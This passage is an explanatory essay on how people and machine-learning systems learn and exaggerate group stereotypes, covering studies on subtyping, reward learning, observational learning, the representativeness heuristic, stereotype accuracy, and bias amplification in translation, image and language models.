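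Structure learning can explain this without assuming that people are stubborn. An observer who meets an unusual member has to judge both what the group is like and whether this person belongs to it. Suppose an observer has rated ten accountants for caution, with an average of 80 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. People from some other, unknown group could have almost any score, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 30. The table shows what happens when an eleventh accountant arrives, with *c* again set to 1. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the membership calculation treats the group's average as known.

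| Eleventh accountant's score | Probability of belonging with the other ten | Fall in the group's average if they belong | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 96% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 81% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 25% | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 1% | 3.6 | under 0.1 |

The most reckless accountant would change the average most if the observer counted them, but the observer almost certainly won't, so a moderately unusual accountant changes the stereotype most. Kunda and Oleson found this pattern in people in 1997, when moderate exceptions shifted participants' stereotypes more than extreme ones did.

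Gershman and Cikara also built a version in which groups can contain smaller groups. For example, an observer might decide that accountants at start-ups are a bolder kind of accountant. Because this subgroup remains part of the larger group, it still shifts the general belief about accountants slightly towards boldness. In the simulation, a slightly unusual person joined the existing group, a moderately unusual one formed a subgroup, and a very unusual one formed a subtype outside the group.

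The model reproduces several other findings about exceptions. Stereotypes change more when the same amount of contrary evidence is spread over several members than when it is concentrated in one, because several mildly unusual people are harder to dismiss as exceptions. They also change more when the exception is otherwise typical. In one study, introverted lawyers who were white and middle class weakened the belief that lawyers are extroverted more than introverted black lawyers did, because participants already saw black lawyers as less typical. Participants who read about an introverted lawyer changed their view of lawyers less if they also learned the size of the lawyer's firm, an irrelevant detail that gave them a way to treat the lawyer as different from other lawyers.

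Surprisingly, distracted people did less subtyping and so changed their stereotypes more. Gershman and Cikara suggest that extra groups take mental effort and that distracted people create fewer of them, which amounts to a lower value of *c*.

This is an impressive range for one model, but psychologists had most of these results before it was built, and reproducing known results is a weak test. Different versions of the model can also make opposite predictions. Seeing more members of a group makes an observer less tolerant of an unusual member in the version without subgroups, but more tolerant in the version with them, because the newcomer has more subgroups to fit into.

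### How unusual is too unusual?

Martinez and colleagues tested the theory more stringently in seven experiments with 2,268 participants in total. In the first, participants saw eight faces and guessed whether each person agreed with eight political statements, learning the right answer after every guess. Seven of the people nearly always took the same side. Depending on the condition, the eighth disagreed with them on none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the statements. Participants then rated how similar each pair of people was, and the researchers used a clustering model to estimate how many groups each participant perceived.

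Participants estimated an average of 1.61 groups when nobody stood out, and 1.66, 1.87, 2.12 and 2.40 as the eighth person disagreed more. The later experiments gave broadly similar results, including one that described all the people as registered Democrats or registered Republicans. Martinez and colleagues conclude that participants treated the eighth person as a subgroup at 25% disagreement and as a separate type from about 50%.

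The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. At 25%, participants rated the eighth person as less similar to the others, but their estimate of the number of groups was hardly different from when there was no exception. An average of 1.66 could also come from some participants seeing one group and others seeing two, with nobody perceiving a group inside a group.

After the ratings, participants guessed the opinion of a new person and stated how sure they were. The theory also predicted how their confidence would change. They would be confident when everyone agreed, and less confident when the eighth person differed moderately, making the group's opinion less clear. If that person differed enough for participants to exclude them from the group, participants would regain their confidence about the rest.

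Confidence did not recover reliably in any of the first five experiments. The researchers tried using fewer people and more statements, telling participants that the task was about forming an impression of a group, doubling the sample, and adding the party labels. In most of these experiments, confidence tended to fall as disagreement increased, but the trend was seldom statistically significant.

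The predicted U-shape appeared only in the last two experiments, which made the participants members of the group. Martinez and colleagues take this as a sign that belonging to a group changes how people learn about it. But the redesign also changed the meaning of the percentages, which now gave the share of the other people who disagreed with the participant. At 50%, those people were evenly split, so nobody could have predicted a newcomer's opinion. At 100%, they all agreed with one another, so the newcomer's opinion was easy to predict. Participants who only counted opinions would have produced the same U-shape without inferring any groups.

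Martinez and colleagues also looked at how similar participants thought the seven conforming people were to one another. In most of the experiments, these ratings dipped and then recovered as the eighth person became more extreme, as the theory suggests. However, the researchers chose this measure after seeing the data, and the recovery was not always statistically significant. The experiments give fairly good support to the idea that people set extreme exceptions aside, but it is much less clear how this affects their beliefs about everyone else.

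### Learning from how people treat you

People also learn about one another from direct dealings, by noticing how those dealings turn out. Psychologists call this instrumental learning. A common model of it has a single rule, which computer scientists also use in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward − old expectation)

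The difference in brackets is the prediction error, or how far the outcome was from what the learner expected. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the expectation.

A stereotype could enter this rule as a prior that sets the starting expectation, or it could change the learning rate. Suppose two players each share half the time, but a learner begins by expecting 70% from one and 30% from the other. With a learning rate of 0.1 for both, twenty rounds with each player bring the expectations to about 52% and 48% on average. If the learner instead uses a rate of 0.03 for the second player, that expectation reaches only about 39%, so the lower rate makes the initial error last longer.

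Schultner, Stillerman and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning*, looked for both effects in a sharing game. Participants read that one group of players came from a prosperous, safe society and that people often saw them as honest and generous. The other group came from a poor, high-crime society, and people often saw them as hostile and dishonest. The researchers based these descriptions on American stereotypes of White and Black people but did not name either race.

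Each group had four players, who shared 70%, 60%, 40% and 30% of the time, so the two groups were equally generous on average. In each of 160 training rounds, participants had two seconds to choose between one player from each group, and they earned money if the chosen player shared. They knew that exactly one of the two would share, so they could infer from each result what both players had done. They then made 96 more choices without seeing the results.

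Participants learned to pick the players who shared more. They also favoured players from the group described favourably more than those players' sharing justified, which somewhat reduced their own earnings. The first experiment had only 61 participants, but the result held in two online repeats and in a fourth experiment that left wealth out of the descriptions.

The researchers compared several models of these choices, and the one that fit best had a different prior and learning rate for each group. It fit better than a bookkeeping model, in which the descriptions set the priors but participants learn about both groups at the same rate, and an individuation model, in which participants ignore the descriptions. A model in which participants follow the descriptions and learn nothing fit worst. According to the estimates, participants expected less from the negatively described group at first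 and updated too little when its members shared.

*Facial misfits accelerate stereotype-based associative learning* complicates this account of learning rates. It found that people learned faster about individuals who went against a gender stereotype, presumably because surprises attract attention. Learning from rewards can also weaken a bias as well as preserve it. In *Learning from financial rewards and punishments reduces the in-group bias*, experience reduced people's tendency to approach members of their own group more readily than members of the other group, but did not change their impressions of either group.

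Artificial agents can learn group preferences from rewards, without reading descriptions of the groups. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* reports that agents with no prior knowledge came to prefer others who looked like them because they had more experience with those agents. The preference brought them no reward, and enough contact with the other group under good conditions removed it. In *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, agents trained in a community where colour helped predict who would cooperate went on to discriminate by colour. Giving them a memory did not prevent this.

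### Trying to ignore a stereotype

Telling participants to disregard the descriptions did not visibly reduce their influence. In one experiment, Schultner and colleagues told 106 people that the descriptions were common stereotypes, that they were unreliable, and that only the behaviour of individual players mattered. In another, 154 people had to pass a quiz on these instructions before playing. The estimated effects of the group were 0.57 and 0.44 in log odds, compared with 0.36 in the experiment that used the same descriptions without a warning, though differences between separate experiments of this size may mean little.

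Participants wrongly estimated that the well-described group had shared more often, which may explain why they favoured it. Someone who believes this can favour that group and still feel that they are judging players purely on their behaviour, as instructed.

The researchers considered a simpler explanation, that participants were just applying the descriptions as a base rate. They point out that the model without learning fitted worst and that the bias persisted despite warnings and a financial incentive to be accurate. These results rule out the possibility that participants learned nothing from the game. They are less decisive against the possibility that participants started from a base rate and had not yet learned enough to overcome it. The argument against that explanation depends on the evidence for separate learning rates.

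The stereotype did not seem to affect one decision. After the third experiment, participants played a trust game in which they could give some of their winnings to each player, choosing from ten amounts with no time limit. The researchers quadrupled the amount given, and the return depended on how that player had behaved earlier. Participants entrusted more to players who had shared more, and the players' group had no statistically significant effect.

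Schultner and colleagues conclude that people can suppress a stereotype when they deliberate. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The estimate was still in the direction of the stereotype (0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 1.45), so the experiment cannot exclude a modest effect. The result is also odd because the same participants had reported that the groups differed in sharing. If they believed this, they should have used it when deciding whom to trust.

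### Acquiring a bias by watching

People can pick up the bias without hearing the stereotype. In a further experiment, 124 new participants watched earlier participants' recorded training rounds. They saw which player the earlier participant chose and whether that player shared, and they knew only that the players came from two groups. When they made their own choices, they favoured the group that had been described positively to the earlier participants. The effect was smaller among 154 people who watched rounds from the quiz experiment, whose participants had all been told to ignore the stereotype.

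Schultner, Lindström and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission of social bias through observational learning*, studied how this happens in six more experiments with 1,550 participants. They explain it by value shaping, which adds a second term to the learning rule. An observer's expectation of a player rises when the player shares and also when the person they are watching chooses that player. In the first experiment, sharing counted about twice as much as being chosen.

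The observers in that experiment did not notice that the person they watched preferred one group, and they thought that group had shared more. Learning from other people's choices is often sensible, since they may know something useful, but these observers had already seen who shared and treated the choices as further evidence of it.

The biases were often small. In the first experiment, the people being watched chose the favoured group about 54% of the time on average, and many had no preference or the opposite one. When the researchers had observers watch more biased people, who chose the favoured group 63% of the time, the observers went on to choose it 61% of the time.

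Choosing whom to deal with also determines whom a person learns about. This can create bias, but it does not explain the observers' bias. In one experiment, some observers saw on every round whether the player who was passed over would have shared, and they became just as biased as observers who did not see this.

What observers believe about the person choosing matters to some extent. Observers followed someone's preferences more closely when they had read that this person did well on a reasoning test. But in another experiment, half the observers believed they were watching a computer choose at random, when the choices came from strongly biased people. These observers acquired the bias too. Seeing one group chosen more often seems to be enough in some cases to pass on a bias, even when the observer has no reason to think the one choosing knows anything.

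### Inferences that nobody checks

All the learning described so far depends on feedback, but people never get feedback on many of their everyday inferences. A pedestrian who crosses the road to avoid a stranger does not find out whether the stranger was dangerous. By Bayes's theorem, the pedestrian's unchecked guess should not change their beliefs, because it is not evidence.

Cox, Xie and Devine (2022), in *Untested assumptions perpetuate stereotyping*, tested how feedback affects people's use of stereotypes. They showed 469 students invented social media profiles of men and asked them to judge whether each man was gay or straight. Some of the men liked shopping and some liked sport, and the students were told that about half of the men were gay. During 20 training profiles, one group got feedback that mostly confirmed the stereotypes about these interests, another got feedback that mostly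 contradicted them, and a third got none. All the students then judged ten more profiles without feedback.

Students whose feedback had mostly confirmed the stereotypes relied on them more in the final ten profiles, by about half a standard deviation. Those with no feedback also relied on them more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reliance did not change among students for whom at least two thirds of the feedback had contradicted the stereotypes. A repeat with 682 students gave similar results, though the increase without feedback was smaller, at 0.18 standard deviations.

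A belief about a group can grow stronger without new evidence if people count their untested guesses as observations. Suppose someone has met ten members of a group, and seven of them had a certain trait. The person then meets ten more, assumes each time that the trait is present, and never finds out. If the person adds these guesses to the tally as observations, the total becomes 17 out of 20, and the estimate rises from 70% to 85%. In self-training, a close counterpart in machine learning, a system labels new examples with its own predictions and then learns from those labels. This can improve a model that is already fairly accurate, but it can also entrench the model's mistakes. Cox and colleagues cite research on this kind of semi-supervised learning as a precedent for their theory.

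Cox and colleagues theorize that when thinking of a group brings a trait to mind, the connection between the two in the brain becomes a little stronger, whether or not the trait is there. Confirmation then strengthens the connection further, while contradiction has to undo the initial strengthening. In their made-up example, the guess alone adds 1 and feedback adds or subtracts 2, so a confirmed guess strengthens the connection by 3 and a contradicted one weakens it by only 1.

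As Cox and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments measured judgments, not brain activity. Other explanations of the results are also possible. Students without feedback may have just found the stereotype an easy rule to follow. The final ten profiles also differed from the training set, which included some profiles with neutral interests. If that change, or practice alone, made everyone rely more on the stereotypes, the contradictory feedback may have worked better than it seemed to, by cancelling out the increase.

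Feedback can counter a stereotype in other tasks. In *Performance-related feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous occupational stereotypes*, people were slower and less accurate with word pairs that clashed with a stereotype about who does which job. They improved after feedback on their performance, and the improvement carried over to new words.

People may misremember their guesses as having been confirmed. In a third experiment, Cox and colleagues gave 289 students feedback on some profiles and not on others, and later asked what feedback they had received. When the students had received no feedback on a profile, they remembered this correctly only about half the time. When they wrongly remembered getting feedback, they remembered it as confirming their original guess 69% of the time. *Many Mickles Make a Muckle* describes earlier research in which people also remembered stereotypical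 information they had never been given.

Only 61% of the false memories fitted the stereotype, significantly fewer than fitted the student's own original guess. Apparently the students were not just stereotyping afresh when they saw the profiles again. Their original guesses had also left a trace in memory, including guesses that went against the stereotype.

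## How learned group beliefs become exaggerated

Someone who remembered every observation correctly, and never counted a guess as an observation, could still end up with a distorted picture of a group. Bordalo and colleagues imagine a person who has all the facts in memory but more easily recalls some types of member, which tend to be the ones that set the group apart. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this way of judging the representativeness heuristic. It could explain how people can know which group has more of a trait but badly misjudge the size of the difference.

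### Distinctive types crowd out common ones

The representativeness of a type, *R*, is its share of the group divided by its share of a comparison group. If *p* is the type's true share of the group, then in one convenient version of the model

believed share = *p* × *R*^ρ / (the sum of *p* × *R*^ρ over all types)

The exponent ρ, which Bordalo and colleagues write as θ, sets how strongly distinctiveness affects recall. Beliefs are accurate when ρ is zero. Dividing by the sum makes the believed shares add up to one.

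Suppose 10% of one group play chess and 5% of another do. For the first group, playing chess has a representativeness of 10/5, or 2, and not playing has a representativeness of 90/95, or about 0.95. With ρ = 1, multiplying each share by its representativeness gives 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 for players and 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.85 for non-players. These sum to 1.05, so the believed share of chess players is 0.20/1.05, or about 19%.

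| ρ | Believed share in the first group | Believed share in the second group | Believed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| 1 | 19% | 2.4% | 17 points |
| 2 | 33% | 1.2% | 32 points |
| 3 | 51% | 0.6% | 51 points |

The mistake amounts to counting the group label more than once. The odds of playing chess are 1 to 9 in the first group and 1 to 19 in the second, so belonging to the first group multiplies the odds by 19/9. Someone with ρ = 1 who estimates the odds for the first group multiplies the second group's odds by 19/9 twice.

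The paper's main example is the belief that people in Florida are old. The table gives the 2010 census shares that Bordalo and colleagues use, and its last two columns show the results of applying the formula to those shares.

| Age | Florida | United States | Believed for Florida, ρ = 1 | Believed for Florida, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 21% | 18% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 29% | 27% |
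| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 27% | 27% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 23% | 29% |

The over-65s are the smallest of the four age groups in Florida but the most distinctive, and someone with ρ = 2 would believe they are the largest. The restaurant workers from earlier are a more extreme case. Among people in the two jobs, 42% of the men and 10% of the women are chefs. Someone with ρ = 1 would believe that about 82% of the men are chefs, and would guess "chef" for every man.

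A stereotype is fairly accurate when the distinctive type is also common. According to the paper, most Swedes are blond, so picturing a Swede as blond causes little error. The worst errors occur when two groups are similar and differ mainly in something rare. Bordalo and colleagues say that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth" because the formula enlarges real differences but never reverses them. It also cannot create a difference between identical groups, because every type then has a representativeness of 1. Beliefs in differences that do not exist need another explanation, such as too little experience of one of the groups.

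A group's stereotype also depends on the comparison group. The Irish seem red-haired compared with other Europeans. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that they would seem Catholic compared with the Scots, because those two groups differ most in religion.

Bordalo and colleagues also apply the model to a group that isn't social: people who test positive for a disease. In their example, 5% of people have the disease, and the test detects 90% of cases but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. About 49% of those who test positive are sick. But sickness is far more common among people who test positive than among those who test negative, so someone with ρ = 1 would put the figure at over 99%. People often make this kind of error, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. The model implies that the error will be large for positive results and tiny for negative ones, because nearly everyone who tests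 negative is healthy.

### T-shirts and voters

To test the role of the comparison group, Bordalo and colleagues showed people 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, beside 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. For some participants, the boys wore the same mix of colours. For others, 12 of the boys wore blue instead of green, which made green distinctive of the girls without changing the girls' shirts. After a few unrelated questions, participants said which colour was most common in each group and how many shirts of each colour they had seen. They earned money for accuracy.

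Among the 301 participants, about 35% wrongly named green, the less common colour, as the most common when the boys and girls matched, and about 46% did so when green was distinctive. Participants had actually seen one more shirt in the more common colour than in green. On average, those in the matching condition thought they had seen 0.54 more, and those in the other condition thought they had seen 0.72 fewer. Confusing the two groups would have made the error more common in the matching condition, where 24 of the 50 children wore green, compared with 12 in the other.

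That was the last and most refined of six such experiments. All six gave effects in the predicted direction, but only two were statistically significant, and those with ordered categories worked better online than in the laboratory. Pooling the four that resembled the T-shirt design, with 741 participants, gives an effect of 9.3 percentage points. The effect is probably real, but it is modest and somewhat fragile. It also comes from a design in which only one of the two groups ever wore the distinctive colour.

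Bordalo and colleagues used political surveys to test whether people exaggerate the differences between real groups. In one survey, American liberals and conservatives gave their own views on 45 moral questions and guessed the views of a "typical" member of each side. The researchers also used answers to ten questions from the American National Election Studies, repeated over several years. In 109 of the 111 comparisons, people thought the gap between the two sides was wider than it was. On average, they overestimated it by 0.62 points on scales that ran up to 6 or 7.

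The size of the error varied as the model predicts. When asked how relevant it was to a moral judgment whether someone had cared for a weak or vulnerable person, conservatives averaged 4.21, but people guessed 3.15. On this question, the answers most distinctive of conservatives were far from their most common answer. On whether it can ever be right to kill a human being, the most distinctive answer was also the most common, and people were off by only 0.09. Beliefs about each side also depended on the other side's true average. With the conservatives' true average held fixed, people placed conservatives 0.58 points further to the right for each point the true liberal average moved left.

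A rival theory is that people overweight whatever is most common in a group, rather than what is most distinctive of it. Bordalo and colleagues compared the two theories by calculating group averages with some of the six possible answers left out. Averages without the one or two least distinctive answers predicted people's beliefs better than the true averages did, while averages without the least common answers never did.

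The election surveys asked people to place the Democratic and Republican *parties*, but Bordalo and colleagues treated the answers as beliefs about the average supporter. A party can be more extreme than its voters, which could explain some of the exaggeration. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the moral questionnaire asked about typical liberals and conservatives, and the exaggeration there was slightly larger (0.66 points, against 0.59).

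### When one member stands for the group

People may also judge a group by a memorable individual. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, turned this idea into geometry. Each person is a point whose coordinates are their features, such as age or test scores. One member of the group is the exemplar, and the observer sees every other member as closer to the exemplar than they really are:

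perceived person = (1 − *s*) × actual person + *s* × exemplar

Here *s* is the strength of the stereotype, from 0 to 1. If *s* is 0.5 and the exemplar scores 20, the observer sees group members who score 40, 60 and 80 as scoring 30, 40 and 50. The group's perceived average falls from 60 to 40, and its members look more alike than they are. The stereotype can also affect some features and not others. For example, an observer may assume that every member of a group is good at maths because one is, but assume nothing about their skill at sport.

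The formula is nearly the same as the employer's rule, which moves the estimate of each person towards the group's mean to correct for luck in the test. An observer who uses a vivid but untypical member in place of the mean adjusts estimates in the same way, but has no justification for moving them in that direction.

Abbasi and colleagues asked what happens to a learning system when people have already distorted its data in one of these ways. They suggest that representativeness would distort the data as people collect it. For example, police officers who associate a group with crime would watch that group more and record more of its offences. The exemplar effect might distort the data when an engineer leaves out features that distinguish the group's members.

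Their demonstrations used invented data. One dataset recorded whether each of 2,000 imaginary job applicants was Asian and whether they were good at maths, which helped an applicant to get an interview. The researchers then raised the recorded share of Asian applicants who were good at maths, using Bordalo and colleagues' formula with values of ρ from 1 to 10. As ρ rose, a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the evidence from each feature, selected more Asian applicants, while its decisions about everyone else stayed the same.

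The regression experiment used the exemplar model. The outcome was −1 times one feature plus 2 times another, with a little noise, and the exemplar was the person with the worst outcome. Ignoring noise, a person with features of 0.2 and 0.8 has an outcome of 1.4, and an exemplar with features of 1 and 0 has an outcome of −1. At *s* = 0.5, the person's recorded features are pulled halfway to the exemplar's, to 0.6 and 0.4, and the regression predicts 0.2. A stronger pull lowers the predictions for the whole group.

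The regression still learned roughly the right formula, because Abbasi and colleagues recalculated each person's outcome from the distorted features. This preserved the link between features and outcomes, even though the records no longer described the people accurately. An engineer who tested the model on records with the same distortion would see nothing wrong. If the outcomes had been accurate, a regression given each person's group could have learned to correct the distortion, because it is the same for every member of a group.

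The same distortion also made k-means clustering sort people by group and recover the real clusters less well. To repair the data, Abbasi and colleagues assume that the groups were alike before the distortion, find the smallest distortion that would explain the difference in the records, and reverse it. This worked on data they had built to satisfy the assumption, but on real data it would also erase any real difference between the groups. Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested their exemplar model on people, whereas the representativeness model had at least some experimental support.

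### How accurate are stereotypes?

If stereotypes exaggerate real differences, they should be both informative and wrong. Psychologists have argued for decades over which to emphasize. Lee Jussim is the best-known defender of accuracy, and his reviews with colleagues describe stereotype accuracy as one of the largest and most repeatable effects in social psychology. Bordalo and colleagues cite one of those reviews for the milder conclusion that stereotypes broadly reflect reality but also show biases.

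How accurate group beliefs appear depends heavily on how researchers score them. Researchers usually ask people what percentage of a group has a trait, or how strongly the group shows it, and compare the answers with census data, test results or the group's descriptions of itself. One score is the discrepancy between the belief and the truth. In Jussim's reviews, a percentage generally counts as accurate if it is within 10 points of the truth, and as a near miss if it is within 20. The other score is the correlation between beliefs and facts across many traits or groups, and the reviews count a correlation of about 0.4 or more as accurate. Most effects in social psychology are smaller than that. The correlations are often above 0.7 when researchers first average all participants' beliefs, which cancels out individual errors, and lower when they score each person separately.

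An exaggerated belief can pass both tests of accuracy. Someone who thinks that 19% of a group play chess, when 10% do, is within 10 points of the truth. Someone who doubles every difference between two groups, believing in gaps of 4, 10 and 20 points where the real ones are 2, 5 and 10, has beliefs that correlate perfectly with the real gaps. High scores on these tests show that people know which groups have more of which traits, but are weak evidence about whether they know how much more.

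The results also depend on what researchers have tested. Most of the evidence for accuracy concerns race, sex and age, largely in North America, and traits for which good records or questionnaires exist. Jussim accepts that beliefs about political groups and national character are less accurate. People exaggerate political differences. In 2005 Antonio Terracciano and colleagues compared beliefs about national character with measured personality in 49 cultures and found almost no relationship.

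Critics object that studies of stereotype accuracy often measure the truth poorly. If people describe their own personality by comparing themselves with their neighbours, a nation of punctual people may not report being punctual. Steven Heine and colleagues found some support for this in 2008. National reputations for conscientiousness correlated with behaviour such as the speed of postal workers and the accuracy of public clocks, but people's self-descriptions did not. This suggests that beliefs about national character may be more accurate than they looked, which helps the defenders of accuracy. Jussim's general answer to doubts about measurement is that without some measure of the truth, nobody can call a stereotype false either.

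In 2017, Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian raised the deeper objection that stereotypes may not be beliefs about percentages at all. People accept that "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" while knowing that very few mosquitoes do. Someone could likewise agree that a group is dangerous and avoid its members, yet give a sensible figure for how many have committed a crime. The percentages people give would then measure their knowledge of statistics and miss the belief that guides their behaviour. The studies in which people's percentages were consistent with one another under Bayes's theorem count against the strongest version of this view, but they did not test whether people act on those percentages.

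The reviews are therefore good evidence against the claim that stereotypes are generally false, but they do not show that a given stereotype is true. Their usual scores would also miss much of the exaggeration that Bordalo and colleagues describe.

### Mistaking a wrong belief for something else

Exaggerated beliefs make discrimination harder to study because researchers usually observe employers' decisions but not their beliefs. Bohren and colleagues call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the same data equally well.

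When the test's reliability is 0.6, the employer's rule gives people with equal scores estimates that differ by 0.4 times the believed difference between their groups. If researchers find that employers rate applicants from one group four points lower than applicants from another group with the same score, the situation in any row of the table could explain the gap.

| Believed difference in averages | True difference | Points deducted out of dislike | Gap in ratings |
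|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Researchers who know that the true difference is 5 points, and assume that employers know this too, will attribute two of the four points to dislike. But the employers in the second row don't dislike anyone. They believe the difference is twice its true size, as someone prone to representativeness might. Researchers who are sure that dislike plays no part could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the employers' beliefs are accurate.

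Bohren and colleagues use the term isodiscrimination curve for all the combinations of beliefs and preferences that would produce the same amount of discrimination. In their review of economic studies published between 1990 and 2018, most papers discussed both dislike and statistical discrimination and tried to tell them apart. Fewer than 7% considered that the beliefs behind statistical discrimination might be wrong. Their own experiment illustrates a way to separate the effects of dislike, accurate beliefs and inaccurate beliefs.

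Accurate figures might change the minds of the employers in the second row, but they would do nothing about the dislike in the third and fourth rows. The employers in the first row already have accurate figures.

### How choosing the likeliest answer turns a tendency into a rule

A learning system can exaggerate a pattern even when it remembers the pattern accurately. An English translation of the Turkish sentence *o bir doktor* normally has to use either "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". Suppose that two thirds of the doctors in a translation system's training data are men, and that the system learns this exactly and gives "he" a probability of 67%. If it always outputs the most likely translation, it will write "he" every time.

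If two thirds of doctors are men, a translation system that has to choose a pronoun makes the fewest errors by always writing "he", which is wrong for a third of doctors. Choosing "he" at random two thirds of the time would match the real proportions, but it would be wrong four times in nine. The exaggeration arises when the system turns a probability into a single pronoun, so its "belief" can be accurate even though its translations never call a doctor "she".

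In language models, a setting called temperature controls this step. The program raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, a two-thirds tendency stays at two thirds. It becomes 80% at 0.5 and 94% at 0.25, and approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards zero.

The temperature formula resembles the one for representativeness, since both raise something to a power and rescale. But temperature exaggerates whatever is most common within a group, while representativeness exaggerates whatever distinguishes that group from another. Among the restaurant workers, representativeness turns the 42% of men who are chefs into a large majority. A system that picks the likeliest job instead outputs "waiter" for both men and women, which erases a real difference of 32 percentage points. Picking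 the likeliest answer widens a gap only when that answer differs between the two groups, as it does for doctors and nurses in the translation.

In 2017 Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained an image-recognition system on photographs in which about 67% of the people cooking were women. When the system labelled new photographs, it identified about 84% of the cooks as women. Researchers usually call it bias amplification when a difference is larger in a system's output than in its training data. The share of cooks labelled as women stayed below 100% because many photographs clearly show whether the cook is a man or a woman, and the system's default to "woman" matters most when they don't. Zhao and colleagues cut the amplification nearly in half by requiring the system's overall predictions to stay close to the proportions in the training data.

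In late 2018, Google took a different approach to translation and began showing both a feminine and a masculine version of some short Turkish sentences, including *o bir doktor*. This removes the exaggeration by not choosing a gender, which works for a single sentence on a screen but less well in the middle of a translated novel.

### Whether language models exaggerate differences between groups

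Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied the model of Bordalo and colleagues to language models in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*. They asked six of these models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten political questions from the American election surveys, then compared the answers with the views of each party's supporters and with the guesses of human respondents. Their measure, γ, is how far a guess moves each party away from the other, as a fraction of the real gap between them.

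For people, γ averaged 0.44. If both sides are exaggerated equally, the gap looks about 1.9 times its real size. For the models, γ ranged from 0.59 to 1.66, which corresponds to a gap 2.2 to 4.3 times the real one. The values varied widely from question to question. Parties may be more extreme than their voters, which is again a problem, but it affects people and models equally, so the comparison between them stands. A second test, on moral values, had no human guesses for comparison, and one of the six models understated the differences.

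The researchers got less exaggerated answers by explaining the heuristic to the models, asking them for reasons, or having them revise a first answer. GPT-4's score for how far its answers lean on the most distinctive position fell from about 115 to between 25 and 33, compared with 18 for the real survey answers. By contrast, the people who played the sharing game kept favouring one group after a similar warning. But the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, got worse after the explanation, and all six models are now old.

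Some companies use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person's age, sex, education and so on, and ask the model how that person would answer. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested this practice on somewhat newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They described real participants from an American survey and from one covering 63 countries, asked the models how each would answer, and calculated how much of the variation in the answers came from differences between groups.

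Political views accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. For attitudes to the roles of men and women, the figures were about 10% and 60 to 69%. In the international survey, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, but by 74 points in one model's answers. These are extreme cases. For Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between groups was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the international one.

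The doctor problem may again explain part of this. One of the prompts asked the model to predict a particular person's answer and to give only one. The best guess is the most common answer among people who fit that person's description, and a simple table of those answers would also make people with the same description look identical. The models behaved this way. Although their answers could vary at random, repeating a prompt from the American survey changed only 1.1% of Sonnet's answers and 2.6% of Haiku's.

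The researchers also asked the models for a probability for each possible answer, so that they did not have to choose one. The overall spread of answers was then much closer to the real population's, but group differences were still exaggerated. In the American survey, group membership typically explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in Sonnet's single answers than in people's answers, and 10 points more in its probabilities. So the models' estimates seem to be already exaggerated before they choose an answer. Chen and colleagues also found no sign that larger models avoid the problem, since Sonnet's probabilities were more stereotyped than those of the smaller Haiku.

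Relying so heavily on the labels did not make the models more accurate. In the American survey, a lookup table of the most common answers among similar people was right about 59% of the time, and no model did better. In the international survey, the table was right about 39% of the time and the models between 17% and 28%.

The same model can exaggerate some group differences and erase others. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four older models invent profiles of Americans. Three of the four made nearly all men and women liberal, which erased a real difference between the sexes. But when the prompt described a Baby Boomer, Llama 3.1 70B made the person conservative in every profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 90%. Always picking the most likely answer would produce this all-or-nothing pattern, but it would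 not explain why the models chose "liberal" for men and women, since only a minority of Americans are liberal.

A result on religion looks more like representativeness. When only a name hinted at race, GPT-4o mini made 80% of the white people in its profiles Jewish and 46% of the Black people Muslim. Neither religion is common in either group. With 50 profiles per group, the particular names may have strongly affected these percentages.

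How much a model exaggerates may also depend on how much text about a group it was trained on. In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped non-Western ones, especially those in the Middle East.

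In all these tests, a model could draw on what people had already written about the groups. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tried to remove that help by using inkblots and abstract paintings, which have no agreed meaning. They asked 300 people what the pictures brought to mind. Other participants predicted what Republicans and Democrats, men and women, or morning people and night people would see. The researchers then tested how well a classifier could identify which group an answer belonged to from the words alone. Random guessing would be right half the time.

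The classifier was right 46 to 60% of the time on people's own answers, so the groups hardly differed. It was right 57 to 79% of the time on people's predictions about the groups, and 71 to 99.9% of the time on predictions by GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model. The models' predictions had little to do with what anyone had seen. Zhao and colleagues call the human pattern exaggeration and the models' pattern hallucination.

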